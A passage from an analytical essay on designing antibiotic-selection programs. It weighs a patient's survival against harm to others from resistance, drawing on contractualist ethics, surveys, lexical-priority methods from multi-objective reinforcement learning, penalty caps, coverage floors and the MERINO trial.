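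Millar's rule does not require an estimate of how much harm each course of antibiotics does to others, so it sets the same threshold for a common penicillin and a last-line drug, although one may do far more harm than the other. *An Effort Worth Making*, a study of Swedish focus groups, suggests that the rule fits the participants' views fairly well. It also warns that everyday risk is an imprecise standard, and that reserving antibiotics for patients at risk of irretrievable harm would leave many others untreated.

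### A small risk of death, or a death

Dying of a resistant infection is as bad as dying of septic shock, but each potential victim of the man's treatment has only a minute chance of dying that way. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* examines the view that we should discount each person's claim by the probability that they will be harmed, then satisfy the strongest claim. Philosophers call this view ex ante because it is based on people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. If the harm from one course of treatment falls evenly on a million people, each has a 1 in 6.2 billion chance of dying from it. On this view, the man's claim is far stronger than any of theirs, and adding more people at the same risk would not change that.

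This reasoning can have the awkward result of saving a leg rather than a life. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* discusses a case in which officials must release a hazard over Florida, where Bob Johnson will lose a leg, or over California, where forty million people each face a small risk of death. Suppose that one Californian is certain to die. If officials discount each person's claim by how unlikely that person is to be harmed, they will spare Johnson's leg and let the Californian die. The rival view, called ex post, counts the eventual victim's claim at full strength even though nobody yet knows who that person is.

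*On Ex Ante Contractualism* concludes that contractualists should adopt the ex post view. The philosopher Tomi Francis objects that the ex ante view gives implausible priority to identified victims, and that the ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons, the idea that a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another. Francis holds that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than save a few people from certain harm.

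A designer can avoid much of this dispute because a penalty weight applies to every patient the system is used for. One course of antibiotics adds almost nothing to a bystander's risk, but all the world's courses together are linked to 1.14 million deaths a year, or about one for every 7,000 people alive. Anyone might one day have septic shock or a resistant infection. People who did not know which they would have, and wanted the best chance of survival, would choose the policy with the fewest deaths. For whole policies, discounting harms by their probability therefore gives the same answer as counting deaths.

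The two answers can still differ when one group gets the treatment and another bears the harm. Jamrozik and Heriot cite an estimate that resistant sepsis kills more than 200,000 newborns a year, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. A patient in a Boston hospital does not face that risk.

### What the public and the specialists think

Dao, Douglas and colleagues (2019), in *Impartiality and infectious disease*, asked 158 American adults online whether doctors should put the individual or society first, on a scale from 1 (always the individual) to 7 (always society). Participants answered about doctors' decisions in general and, after reading a short explanation of antibiotic resistance, about decisions on antibiotics. Each time, they answered for an unspecified doctor and patient and for their own doctor treating them.

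| Question | Put the individual first | Put society first | Average score, any doctor | Average score, own doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical decisions in general | 50.3% | 32.0% | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Antibiotics and resistance | 39.2% | 45.5% | 4.04 | 3.79 |

People gave more weight to society when they were told about resistance, and less when they imagined themselves as the patient. Dao and colleagues argue that policy should give more weight to informed and impartial opinions, and that these show significant support for putting society first. Even among these opinions the support is weak, because the score of 4.04 is almost exactly the middle of the scale. The scenarios also concerned mild infections that clear up without treatment, and they caution against applying the results to severe illness. A survey about septic shock would have to explain what an inactive drug does to the patient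 as well as what resistance does to society.

Davis, Schermuly and colleagues (2024) interviewed 51 practitioners, scientists and policy-makers in Australia and the United Kingdom for *Risk individualisation and moral injury in the treatment of infection*. A paediatrician described being told both never to miss sepsis and not to prescribe antibiotics unnecessarily. Doctors expected to be blamed personally if they missed sepsis, but nobody would blame them for a resistant infection years later. Some decisions that appear to put the patient first may therefore be made to protect the doctor.

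Restrictions can also harm the people who enforce them. In the AMA Journal of Ethics, James Cutrell and James Sanders describe hospital pharmacists whom colleagues dismiss as "antibiotic police", and warn that repeated conflicts like this contribute to burnout.

One microbiologist told Davis and colleagues about recommending penicillin in cases where it would be fine 99% of the time, but the doctor in charge would refuse to accept the 1% risk. If that 1% is the chance that penicillin fails, counting present and future patients equally can support either of them. In septic shock, a 1% chance of failure amounts to one death per 1,000 patients, about six times the average harm of a course. The doctor is therefore right if the alternative is an ordinary broad drug, but the microbiologist is right if it is a carbapenem, which may cause one death per 280 courses or more. Better estimates might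 resolve what sounds like a disagreement about values.

### Three patients

The ethical positions differ less about real patients than their premises suggest.

| Position | Septic shock, common drug | Septic shock, last working drug of its class | Dying patient with little to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient first | Treat | Treat | Treat if the patient wants it and relief is likely to outweigh side effects |
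| Impartial | Treat | Treat if the patient probably needs this drug | Depends on the drug, and on whether lives or years count |
| Two levels | Treat | Treat under rules that reserve the drug for such patients | Follow a public rule |
| Refinement | Treat, because cefazolin is not an acceptable substitute | Treat unless another drug is about as good | Choose the least harmful drug that gives the same relief |

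Treating a patient in shock is hardest to justify when only one drug still works. Suppose the laboratory has shown that only a carbapenem will work, and that it saves one life per ten courses. The earlier estimates put the harm to others at one death per 65 to 280 courses. An impartial doctor would still give the drug, because it would save between 6 and 28 lives for each death it caused.

That answer would be reversed only if each course of the drug caused, on average, more than a tenth of a death. A 2% chance of starting an outbreak that killed ten people would be enough. Nobody can rule out that risk for a drug with no successor, but isolating the patient and keeping the course short would reduce it without withholding treatment. Hospitals also save such drugs so that they will work for patients like this one. Holding the drug back saves lives only if giving it now would deprive more than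 one later patient, on average, of the same chance of survival.

The positions differ when nobody knows whether the patient needs the last-line drug. An impartial doctor would withhold it if it added only two percentage points of coverage, because that is too little to offset even the lower estimate of harm to others. A doctor who put the patient first would give it if its side effects were no worse than the alternative's. So would a doctor who followed Millar's rule, because going without it would add a 1 in 500 risk of death, which exceeds even the risk that people may consent to. For patients in shock, then, the dispute is about small gains in coverage from drugs that do unusual harm to others.

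An invented case in the AMA Journal of Ethics concerns LK, a 75-year-old woman with advanced lung cancer. She has pneumonia behind a tumour that blocks part of her lung. She is moving to hospice care and asks whether to keep taking antibiotics, which may ease her symptoms without curing the infection.

An impartial answer depends on whether one counts years of life or lives. Suppose that LK would live another month if she survived the infection, that antibiotics raise her chance of surviving it by one percentage point, and that each person who dies from resistance loses 20 years of life. Antibiotics then add an average of 0.3 days to her life. An ordinary course takes an average of 1.2 days from other people, and a carbapenem takes at least 26. Counting years therefore favours stopping either drug, ignoring symptom relief. Counting lives favours continuing an ordinary drug, because a 1 in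 100 chance of saving her outweighs a 1 in 6,200 chance of killing someone else.

LK's own interests may settle the question before future patients are considered. Noah Boton and Jeffrey Larnard, who discuss her case, cite a study in which symptoms improved in only about 60% of patients treated near the end of life. In another study, 35% of patients with advanced cancer who received antimicrobials in hospital had an adverse drug reaction. If LK is likely to feel worse on the drug, every position supports stopping it.

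If the drug does ease her breathing, commentators do disagree about whether LK should get it. Boton and Larnard want doctors to consider resistance, especially when the benefit is small, but to respect LK's informed decision. In the same issue, Jeannie Cimiotti and colleagues argue for moving the focus from the patient's autonomy to the common good. Millar would reject routine antibiotics for terminally ill patients and require a reason to expect a substantial benefit in each case. Because a program may score only survival, LK's doctors should ask her what she wants before they consult its ranking.

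## Putting survival first within a stated tolerance

If harm to others should only decide between treatments that are good enough for the patient, a designer can program this using lexical priority. Under this rule, a second goal counts only among options that are equally good on the first. The name comes from how dictionaries sort words, by the first letter and then by the second only when the first letters match.

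In its strict form, the rule has two steps. The program estimates the patient's chance of survival with each drug and discards every drug that falls short of the best. If more than one remains, it picks the one that does the least harm to other people. Writing $S$ for survival and $R$ for harm through resistance, drug 1 beats drug 2 when

$$S_1 > S_2 \quad\text{or}\quad (S_1 = S_2 \ \text{and}\ R_1 < R_2).$$

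Cefazolin gives the man with septic shock a chance of survival 3.65 percentage points lower than piperacillin-tazobactam does, so the program discards it in the first step, regardless of the size of any resistance penalty.

### Why no penalty weight can do the same

Lowering the penalty weight in a weighted score reduces how much survival can be traded for a lower penalty, but some loss always remains possible because the difference in survival between two drugs can be smaller still. Setting the weight to zero prevents any such loss, but then two drugs that offer the same survival get the same score, even if their penalties differ.

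John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a single score per outcome can represent a person's preferences among gambles exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms. The person can compare any two gambles (completeness), and the comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity). Mixing the same third gamble into both sides doesn't change which is better (independence). If one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one (continuity).

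Strict priority for survival breaks the continuity axiom. Suppose the best outcome is that the patient survives and nobody else suffers, the middle outcome is that he survives but his treatment promotes some resistance, and the worst is that he dies. A gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle outcome if the chance of death is zero, but worse if the chance is even one in a billion. Continuity requires some chance of death at which the gamble and the middle outcome are equally good, and under strict priority there isn't one.

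In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have a numerical form. Each outcome gets an ordered list of numbers instead of a single number, and the first number that differs decides the comparison. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this theorem to sequences of decisions. Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open, so the paper adds an axiom called "Safety First", under which any chance of one critical outcome is worse than any gamble that avoids it. The list then needs only two numbers, the probability of avoiding the critical outcome and the expected value of everything else when that outcome is avoided.

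For a fixed set of drugs and patients, a single score can still give the same answers as strict priority for survival. If survival estimates come in whole percentage points and ecological cost runs from 0 to 1, any weight on that cost below 0.01 will do this. But the weight has to be small enough for the smallest difference in estimated survival between two drugs in any patient the program will ever see, and designers seldom know how small that difference is.

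### Why survival almost never ties

Shakerinava and colleagues caution that lexical orders suit only goals that people would never trade against each other, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice. Survival no longer looks like such a goal when the difference between treatments is very small. Suppose that meropenem's coverage is 0.01 percentage points higher than piperacillin-tazobactam's. If every hundred inactive treatments cause ten extra deaths, as assumed earlier for septic shock, meropenem saves one patient in 100,000. Giving the patient's survival strict priority would still mean choosing meropenem, even though those 100,000 courses would kill about 360 other people at the lower estimate of a carbapenem's harm, one death per 280 courses.

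The difference in coverage may not be real. If a hospital tests 1,000 cultures and finds 95% of them susceptible, its estimate of the drug's coverage has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Reducing that error to 0.01 points would take nearly five million cultures. Under a strict rule, many choices therefore depend on statistical noise and almost none on ecological harm. The Boston algorithm with no resistance penalty worked in much this way, and it prescribed almost nothing but second-line drugs.

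Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the same difficulty for moral theories that absolutely forbid some acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, when nobody can be certain whether an act is of the forbidden kind. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory with a lexical order, and asks how likely the more important consideration must be before it takes priority. If any chance is enough, the lesser goods never count, because almost every act carries some tiny risk, but if certainty is required, the priority never applies. A threshold between the two avoids both results, but paradoxically two acts can then be permissible separately and forbidden together, because each risk is below the threshold and their sum is above it.

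Criminal trials are one of Huemer's examples. A court that convicts only when it is absolutely certain of guilt will convict nobody, but if it accepts a small chance of error in each case, it will almost certainly punish someone innocent over enough cases.

In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith imagines a doctor with three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but can also kill the patient, with chances of 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If a death counts as infinitely bad, all three medicines have the same infinitely bad expected value, so the doctor has no reason to choose the safest. Ordered lists of numbers solve this problem because they rank the medicines by risk of death. But they also imply that nobody should drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, since the drive carries a tiny risk of killing someone.

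One remedy is to ignore risks below a cut-off, but Smith shows that the answer then depends on how finely one divides the risk. A program that judges each bacterium separately could have this problem. Suppose a narrow drug misses ten bacteria that might be responsible, and each adds 0.9 deaths per 1,000 patients. Each risk is below a cut-off of 1 per 1,000, but together they add 9 deaths per 1,000. The cut-off should therefore apply to the total loss of survival.

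Smith's own solution is to ignore a risk only if the bad outcome would be abnormal, meaning it would need a special explanation. This avoids the problem of division but helps little with antibiotics. An infection that a narrow drug misses needs no special explanation, so the doctor could not ignore that risk, and the rule would again favor the broader drug, however small its added benefit.

### Treating close options as equal

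Engineers have generally used a threshold. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) let the designer set a "slack", which is how much the program may give up on the first goal to do better on the second. They tested it on route planning for a car that can drive itself on main roads. While the driver was alert, travel time came first, but the program could add up to ten seconds to the expected travel time to use roads where the car could take over.

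Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that fits the choice of a drug. With survival as the first goal and a tolerance of $\tau$, the program keeps the set

$$K = \{a : S(a) \ge \max_{a'} S(a') - \tau\}$$

and chooses the option in $K$ that does the least harm to others. The options in $K$ are near-equivalent to the best one, and a tolerance of zero gives strict priority.

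How the drugs are compared matters, because applying the tolerance to one pair at a time can produce circular preferences. Suppose a patient's chance of survival is 90.0% with drug A, 89.2% with drug B and 88.4% with drug C, that A does the most harm to others and C the least, and that the tolerance is one percentage point. B ranks above A because their survival chances differ by only 0.8 points and B does less harm. C ranks above B for the same reason. But A ranks above C, because their survival chances differ by 1.6 points, which exceeds the tolerance.

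A program that compares drugs in pairs and carries the winner forward can therefore recommend any of the three to the patient, depending on their order in the database. If it starts with A and B, it ends with C; if it starts with B and C, it ends with A; and if it starts with A and C, it ends with B.

The definition from Skalse and colleagues removes the circle because it compares every drug with the best one. The best drug is A, with 90.0% survival, so A and B qualify, C does not, and the program chooses B. If the hospital runs out of A, B becomes the best drug, with 89.2% survival. C is now within a point of the best, so the program switches from B to C. The shortage of A therefore lowers the patient's chance of survival by 0.8 percentage points, even though he would not have received A.

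A designer can prevent this by keeping A as the benchmark even when it is out of stock. Another option is to require a fixed level of survival. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) illustrates this kind of threshold with a traveller who needs to arrive within 30 minutes, rather than within 20% of the fastest possible time.

| What the program compares each drug with | All three drugs in stock | A out of stock |
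|---|---|---|
| Another drug, in pairs | Depends on the order | C |
| The best drug in stock | B | C |
| The best suitable drug, in stock or not | B | B |
| A fixed survival of 89% | B | B |

A fixed survival level works only when patients have similar risks. If the best drug offers 99% survival, a level of 89% lets the program give up ten percentage points. If the best drug offers 70%, no drug reaches that level, and the program picks the one with the highest survival. It is safer to compare each option with the best suitable drug for that patient.

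A tolerance is useful mainly because it limits the damage from a badly chosen penalty. In the earlier example of ecological ratings from 0 to 1, a weight of only 0.1 was enough for the man to receive cefazolin. With a tolerance of one point, he would not receive it whatever the rating or weight.

Inside the tolerance, though, harm to others takes absolute priority. Suppose B causes one fewer death among other people per million courses than A. The program would still choose B, giving up 8,000 patients' lives per million courses to save one other person. A better design uses the tolerance to decide which drugs remain eligible, then ranks those drugs by the ordinary weighted score. The score gives small differences little weight, and the tolerance limits the loss if the score is wrong.

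Neither part protects a patient whose benefit the program underestimates. In the earlier example of a patient in shock with a previous resistant infection, meropenem raised survival by three points, but the model predicted a gain of only about one. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, the program would treat the two drugs as near-equivalent and withhold meropenem.

An experiment by Skalse and colleagues shows an extreme form of this. Their programs steered a simulated car through a busy junction. The first goal was to avoid collisions and the second was to reach the destination. None of the programs learned to avoid collisions much better than a car driven at random, but they still got better at reaching the destination. The researchers describe this as failing gracefully. In a hospital, a model that cannot tell which drugs are better for survival would treat them all as near-equivalent and give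 every patient the one that does the least ecological harm.

### Small losses every day

Doctors reconsider antibiotics daily, and a program can apply its tolerance each time. Suppose a program reviews a patient's treatment on five mornings and each time picks an option with a chance of survival 0.8 points below the best available. Every choice is within the one-point tolerance, but together they lower the patient's chance of survival by about 4 points, or one extra death per 25 patients. This is an example of Huemer's paradox, and it happens because the program compares each option only with the best one still available that morning, which leaves out the losses from earlier days.

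Skalse and colleagues prove a limit on the total. If each decision may lose up to $\tau$ and the program discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ at each step, the whole sequence loses at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

With the common discount factor of 0.99, the limit on the total loss of survival is 100 times the tolerance for a single decision. A tolerance of one percentage point per decision therefore guarantees nothing, because it allows a total loss of up to 100 points.

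Wray and colleagues instead start with a limit $\delta$ on the total loss and allow each decision to lose only $(1-\gamma)\delta$. If the limit is one point, each decision can lose only 0.01 points, which brings back most of the problems of strict priority. Tercan and Prabhu observe that allowances small enough to provide a guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want. They make a similar objection to the method of Skalse and colleagues. The proof that this method learns the correct order requires a tolerance smaller than the gap between any two actions, which absorbs errors in the estimates but leaves no room for a deliberate trade.

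Both limits cover the worst case over an endless series of decisions, but a course of antibiotics is short. For five undiscounted daily decisions, a total of one point allows 0.2 points a day. A program could also keep one allowance for the whole course and subtract each expected loss as it occurs. It could then use none of the allowance on the first day, when the bacterium is unknown and a mistake does the most harm, and save it for de-escalation after the laboratory results arrive.

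Hospital policies also need to account for losses in survival that add up over time. If a hospital replaces its standard drug every few years with one that is nearly as effective, survival can fall a little each time, even though each new drug passes a comparison with the previous one. Comparing each candidate with the original drug as well would limit the total loss.

### How large a tolerance is defensible

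On the impartial view, a patient should give up no more survival than other people gain. The tolerances therefore follow from the earlier estimates of harm per course. The last column of the table shows how much coverage a patient in septic shock could lose, assuming that every hundred inactive treatments cause ten extra deaths.

| Basis for the tolerance | Survival given up, in percentage points | Coverage given up in septic shock, in percentage points |
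|---|---|---|
| Everyday risk, as Millar proposes | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Average harm of an antibiotic course | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| Harm of a carbapenem course | 0.36 to 1.5 | 3.6 to 15 |
| Margin used in the MERINO trial | 5 | 50 |

No single tolerance suits every drug. A tolerance of one percentage point of survival is within the range for sparing a carbapenem, but it is about 60 times too large for sparing an ordinary broad-spectrum drug. A designer who wants one tolerance for all drugs should use the smaller one that suits ordinary broad-spectrum drugs, or set a separate rule for carbapenems.

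The last row comes from a non-inferiority trial, a common source of ready-made tolerances. Such a trial tests whether one treatment is worse than another by more than a stated margin. A drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for its disadvantage lies below the margin, so a drug that passes with a margin of 5 points usually had an observed disadvantage well under 5 points.

A program that used the same 5 points as its tolerance would lose that protection, because it would accept any drug whose best estimate was up to 5 points worse. For the man with septic shock, cefazolin is 3.65 points worse than piperacillin-tazobactam, so the program would treat the two as near-equivalent and prescribe cefazolin.

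### MERINO, a test of near-equivalence

The MERINO trial tested whether doctors could safely use piperacillin-tazobactam instead of meropenem, a carbapenem. *Effect of Piperacillin-Tazobactam vs Meropenem on 30-Day Mortality* (Harris, Tambyah and colleagues, 2018) describes patients enrolled at 26 hospitals in nine countries, all with *E. coli* or *Klebsiella* in their blood that resisted ceftriaxone but tested susceptible to both trial drugs. Many such bacteria make enzymes that destroy ceftriaxone and similar drugs. Tazobactam blocks these enzymes, and some observational studies had suggested that the combination worked well enough, but others had suggested it did not.

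The researchers set the margin at 5 percentage points of mortality after asking specialists for the largest difference they would find clinically acceptable. They expected about 14% of the meropenem group to die, so the margin would have allowed roughly a third more deaths. Only 3.7% died, and at that rate a 5-point increase would have more than doubled the deaths.

Within 30 days, 23 of 187 patients on piperacillin-tazobactam had died (12.3%), compared with 7 of 191 on meropenem (3.7%). The difference was 8.6 percentage points, with an upper confidence limit of 14.5. The researchers stopped the trial early for harm and futility. They calculated that if deaths on piperacillin-tazobactam continued at the same rate, more than 43% of patients on meropenem would have had to die for the trial to show non-inferiority.

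A program that equates laboratory activity with benefit would have rated the two drugs as equal and chosen piperacillin-tazobactam to spare the carbapenem. At the trial's rates, that choice would lead to one extra death per 12 patients treated, while meropenem leads to one death among other people per 65 to 280 courses. The trial also did not show the expected ecological benefit. Carbapenem-resistant bacteria were later found in 3.2% of patients on piperacillin-tazobactam and 2.1% of those on meropenem, although there were too few cases to rule out a benefit, and the trial did not measure spread to other people.

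The trial may overstate the difference. Trials stopped early for harm tend to exaggerate it, and the same counts are compatible with a true difference of only about 3 points. The meropenem group had more infections from the urinary tract, which are less deadly, but adjusting for this and for patients' other diseases only lowered the odds ratio from 3.69 to 3.41. Patients entered the trial about two days after their first positive blood culture, when roughly 40% no longer had fever or other measured signs of infection. The result therefore applies to choosing a drug after test results arrive, and is weaker evidence about the first dose in septic shock.

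The main dispute is over the laboratory tests. Each hospital had used its own methods to classify patients' bacteria as susceptible. When a central laboratory retested 306 samples with test strips, 3.9% were not susceptible to piperacillin-tazobactam by the European standard and 1.3% by the American one. Harris and colleagues found no clear link between these measurements and deaths. They also found that about two thirds of the bacteria carried genes for other enzymes, such as OXA-1, that may weaken tazobactam.

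In 2021, Henderson and colleagues retested the stored bacteria with broth microdilution, a more reliable method, and found that about 6% were not susceptible to piperacillin-tazobactam. Excluding patients with those bacteria reduced the difference in mortality to 5 percentage points, with an interval from 1 point fewer deaths to 10 points more. Faulty tests may explain part of the original result. This should not reassure a designer much, because a hospital's program would rely on the same kind of routine tests that misclassified these bacteria.

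A second trial, PETERPEN, is repeating the comparison, also with a non-inferiority design. Bitterman, Koppel and colleagues (2021) published its protocol as *Piperacillin–tazobactam versus meropenem for treatment of bloodstream infections*. The ctis.eu registry entry, *PipEracillin Tazobactam versus mERoPENem for treatment of bloodstream infections*, lists it as still recruiting, with 490 patients planned at 18 sites.

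PETERPEN could show whether the large difference in MERINO was real, but it is too small to show that the drugs are equivalent to within one percentage point. If 8% of patients died on each drug, a trial of 490 patients could at best rule out a loss in survival of about 5 points. Ruling out a loss of one point would take about 23,000 patients, and a loss of 0.1 points about 2.3 million. Laboratory records can measure small differences in coverage with far fewer resources, but MERINO shows that two drugs with the same measured coverage can still differ in survival. A program should therefore add a margin for that uncertainty to the predicted loss before comparing it with the tolerance, with a larger margin for pairs of drugs that no trial has compared.

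## Caps on the penalty and minimum coverage

A tolerance removes the worse drugs before the program considers harm to others. A designer can also keep every drug in the comparison and limit the penalty instead. Under a cap, the program adds up a drug's penalties for resistance, cost and transmission, then subtracts either that total or the cap, whichever is smaller. If $S(a)$ is the patient's chance of survival with drug $a$, $P(a)$ is the total penalty in the same units and $\kappa$ is the cap,

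$$\text{Score}(a) = S(a) - \min(P(a), \kappa).$$

Suppose the cap is 0.2 percentage points of survival. Every drug's penalty then lies between 0 and 0.2 points, so a drug whose estimated survival is more than 0.2 points below the best one cannot be chosen. By the system's estimate, no decision can raise a patient's risk of death by more than 2 in 1,000, however badly the designers chose the weights. The man with septic shock gets piperacillin-tazobactam, because cefazolin would lower his chance of survival by 3.65 points, about 18 times the cap.

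The cap has to be expressed in survival, not money. At £20,000 per year of life, 0.2 percentage points of survival are worth £200 for a patient who would live five more years. For a patient who would live one more month, £200 equals 12 points of survival, which is more than an antibiotic adds even in septic shock. A program with a fixed cap of £200 could therefore withhold treatment from the second patient altogether.

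If the weights are far too high, every drug's penalty reaches the cap and the penalties cancel out. The program then picks the drug with the best survival, as if there were no resistance penalty. This is much safer for the patient than the same error without a cap, but it leads to overuse of broad drugs, and the hospital may not notice that the penalty has stopped working.

A low cap can also block a justified penalty. If meropenem would raise a patient's chance of survival by 0.3 percentage points, a program with a 0.2-point cap recommends it. At that rate, the drug saves one patient per 333 courses, but on the earlier estimates, the resulting resistance kills at least one other person per 280. A designer could set a higher cap for carbapenems or accept the extra deaths in exchange for protection against a wrong weight.

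### One cap for all the penalties

The cap must apply to the sum of the penalties. Suppose a broad drug adds five percentage points of coverage for a patient in shock. If every hundred inactive treatments cause ten extra deaths, the drug raises survival by 0.5 points. With separate caps of 0.2 points on resistance, cost and transmission, the total penalty can reach 0.6 points, which is enough for the program to withhold the drug. This would cause 5 extra deaths per 1,000 such patients, although each cap appears to allow only 2. A single cap on the total prevents this, even if someone later adds a fourth penalty or the designer counts the same deaths under both resistance and transmission.

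The total penalty also needs a lower limit, because the transmission penalty can be negative. A bonus of one point would let a drug rank above another that was up to 1.2 points better for the patient. Limiting the gap between the highest and lowest totals to 0.2 points prevents this and still gives some credit for preventing infections.

No cap protects a patient whose benefit from treatment the program underestimates. If a program learned from the unadjusted Asian records, which masked a benefit of about 7 percentage points, a patient could lose 35 times as much as a 0.2-point cap appears to allow.

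### A floor on coverage

A coverage floor excludes every drug whose predicted coverage is below a set minimum. The program then picks the remaining drug that does the least harm to others. With a floor of 90%, the program excludes cefazolin for the man with septic shock because its coverage is 57.9%, but keeps piperacillin-tazobactam, which has 94.4%. The size of the resistance penalty doesn't affect which drugs are excluded, because the program uses it only to rank the rest.

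When no drug meets the minimum coverage, the program should recommend the option with the highest coverage rather than defaulting to a first-line drug, as the Boston threshold method does. The options should include drug combinations. In the Stanford test data from *Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection* (Corbin, Sung and colleagues, 2022), piperacillin-tazobactam was active in 90% of infections alone and in 96% when combined with vancomycin.

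A coverage minimum does not distinguish between drugs that meet it. If one drug has 91% coverage and another has 99%, and both meet the minimum, the program picks the first even if that drug does only slightly less ecological harm. In septic shock, the extra eight points of coverage would save 0.8 lives per hundred patients, a benefit about 50 times the average harm from a course of antibiotics.

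### Where the floors come from

Some designers have based their minimum coverage on surveys of doctors. In *Empiric Antibiotic Treatment Thresholds for Serious Bacterial Infections*, Cressman, MacFadden and colleagues (2018) asked 238 Canadian doctors about four hypothetical patients with sepsis, two severely ill and two mildly ill. The median doctor wanted at least 90% coverage for the severely ill patients and 80% for the mildly ill, whether the infection came from the urinary tract or an unknown source. Opinions varied widely; for mild sepsis from an unknown source, the middle half of the answers ranged from 70% to 89.5%.

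The doctors estimated that the drugs they would prescribe had about 90% coverage in all four cases. For mildly ill patients, that was about ten percentage points above the minimum they would accept, which leaves room for narrower drugs.

In *Factors influencing choices of empirical antibiotic treatment for bacterial infections*, Vu, Vu and colleagues (2020) put the same cases to medical professionals applying for postgraduate training in Hanoi. About 400 people gave a minimum coverage for each case. The averages were all between 68% and 72% and hardly changed with severity. Between 12% and 16% of respondents chose treatments that they thought fell short of their own minimum.

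Local resistance may have made 90% seem unrealistic to the Vietnamese respondents, and many had only a few years' experience. A 70% floor would still be dangerous in septic shock, because it could leave 30 of every 100 infected patients without an active drug, which would cause about three deaths. Surveys like these measure what doctors find acceptable, which depends partly on what they are used to.

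The Infectious Diseases Society of America uses the two Canadian figures in its guideline for complicated urinary infections, which include the man's. Trautner, Cortés-Penfield and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Practice Guideline by Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA)*, advise doctors to assess severity first, then avoid drugs that the patient's earlier urinary bacteria resisted, then check for allergies and other problems specific to the patient. If the patient has sepsis, the doctor also consults the hospital's antibiogram, a table showing how often each kind of bacterium is susceptible to each drug in tests. The chosen drug should work against at least 90% of the most relevant bacteria in septic shock and at least 80% in sepsis without shock. Decera Clinical, a medical education provider, attributes these minimums to mortality modelling done for the guideline.

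The 90% coverage floor for septic shock and the 80% floor for sepsis without shock allow similar numbers of extra deaths. The guideline estimates that an inactive first drug multiplies the odds of death by 1.56. If 30% of patients in shock die on an active drug, about 40% would die on an inactive one, so a 90% floor limits the extra deaths to about one per hundred patients. In sepsis without shock, with 9% mortality on an active drug, an 80% floor limits them to about 0.9 per hundred. The panel considers the odds ratio very uncertain and probably too high, partly because the estimate left out studies that had found no effect before adjustment.

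The guideline sets no coverage floor for patients without sepsis. In slides on the guideline, Trautner (2026) explains that their mortality is below 5% and that an inactive first drug has little effect on it. A drug with 60% coverage would cause about 0.2 extra deaths per hundred patients at 1% mortality and about one at 5%, which is as many as the floors allow in sepsis. The case for having no floor is therefore weaker for frail patients whose mortality is near 5%.

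A designer cannot copy the guideline's percentages unchanged, because they apply to the most relevant bacterium, usually *E. coli*, and not to every microbe that could be responsible. In an example antibiogram from Corbin and colleagues, 89% of *E. coli* are susceptible to ceftriaxone. Ceftriaxone would therefore pass the guideline's 80% floor, but it was active in only 66% of their Stanford infections, which came from several parts of the body. An 80% floor on coverage of the whole infection is stricter than the guideline's.

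### Early-IDEAS

Early-IDEAS, the Toronto algorithm that Bucheeri and colleagues tested, bases its coverage floors on the Canadian survey. For Gram-negative infections, its models predict each drug's coverage from the patient's age, sex, previous hospital stays, previous antibiotics and any resistant bacteria found in the past year. The algorithm then recommends the narrowest drug whose predicted coverage exceeds the floor. It uses separate rules to decide whether to add vancomycin, and follows local guidelines instead for some conditions, such as pneumonia caught outside hospital.

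The minimum coverage depends on qSOFA, a bedside score from 0 to 3 that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. The minimum is 80% for patients who score below 2, and 90% for those who score above 2 or receive vasopressors. The published rule leaves out a score of exactly 2, which 16 of the 107 patients had. A hospital would have to choose a minimum for that score before using the algorithm.

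Doctors had given piperacillin-tazobactam to 52 patients, but the algorithm recommended it for 17. Most of the narrower recommendations were for ceftriaxone or ciprofloxacin. Doctors had given meropenem to five patients, but the algorithm recommended it for eight because some patients had a high predicted risk of resistance. A minimum coverage requirement can therefore lead to broader treatment as well as narrower.

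Ten patients were on vasopressors, and the algorithm recommended narrower treatment for seven of them despite the 90% floor. These patients have the most to lose from a wrong prediction, but Bucheeri and colleagues do not report separately how many had infections that the narrower drug would not have covered.

The algorithm chose active treatment for 12 of the 17 patients with confirmed bloodstream infections (71%), which is below both floors, although the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 90%. It did so for 80% of the 25 patients with other positive cultures. It matched the doctors in both groups, but that does not show that it met its own floor.

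### When the limit applies to an average

Early-IDEAS applies its floor to each patient, but some methods apply a floor to a group as a whole. For pneumonia in intensive care, *A Comparison of Different Strategies for Optimizing the Selection of Empiric Antibiotic* chose treatments expected to cover at least 85% of patients. It justified that figure partly by citing a survey of doctors' thresholds. A group can meet such a target even if the drug is unlikely to work for some of its members.

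The same problem arises in a constrained Markov decision process, a mathematical framework for planning a sequence of decisions. The program optimizes one quantity while keeping the expected value of another within a limit. For example, it might use as few broad courses as possible while keeping average coverage at 90% or more.

Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients in septic shock. For 90 of them, the narrow drug has 95% coverage and the broad drug 96%. The other ten have had resistant infections before, and their coverage is 45% with the narrow drug and 90% with the broad one. If everyone receives the narrow drug, average coverage is exactly 90%, which meets the program's target without any use of the broad drug. But the ten high-risk patients bear more than four fifths of the loss in survival.

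| Rule | Broad courses used | Average coverage | Lowest coverage for any patient | Deaths from inactive treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 90% | 0 | 90.0% | 45% | 1.00 |
| Average of at least 91% | 2.2 on average | 91.0% | 45% | 0.90 |
| Floor of 90% for each patient | 10 | 94.5% | 90% | 0.55 |
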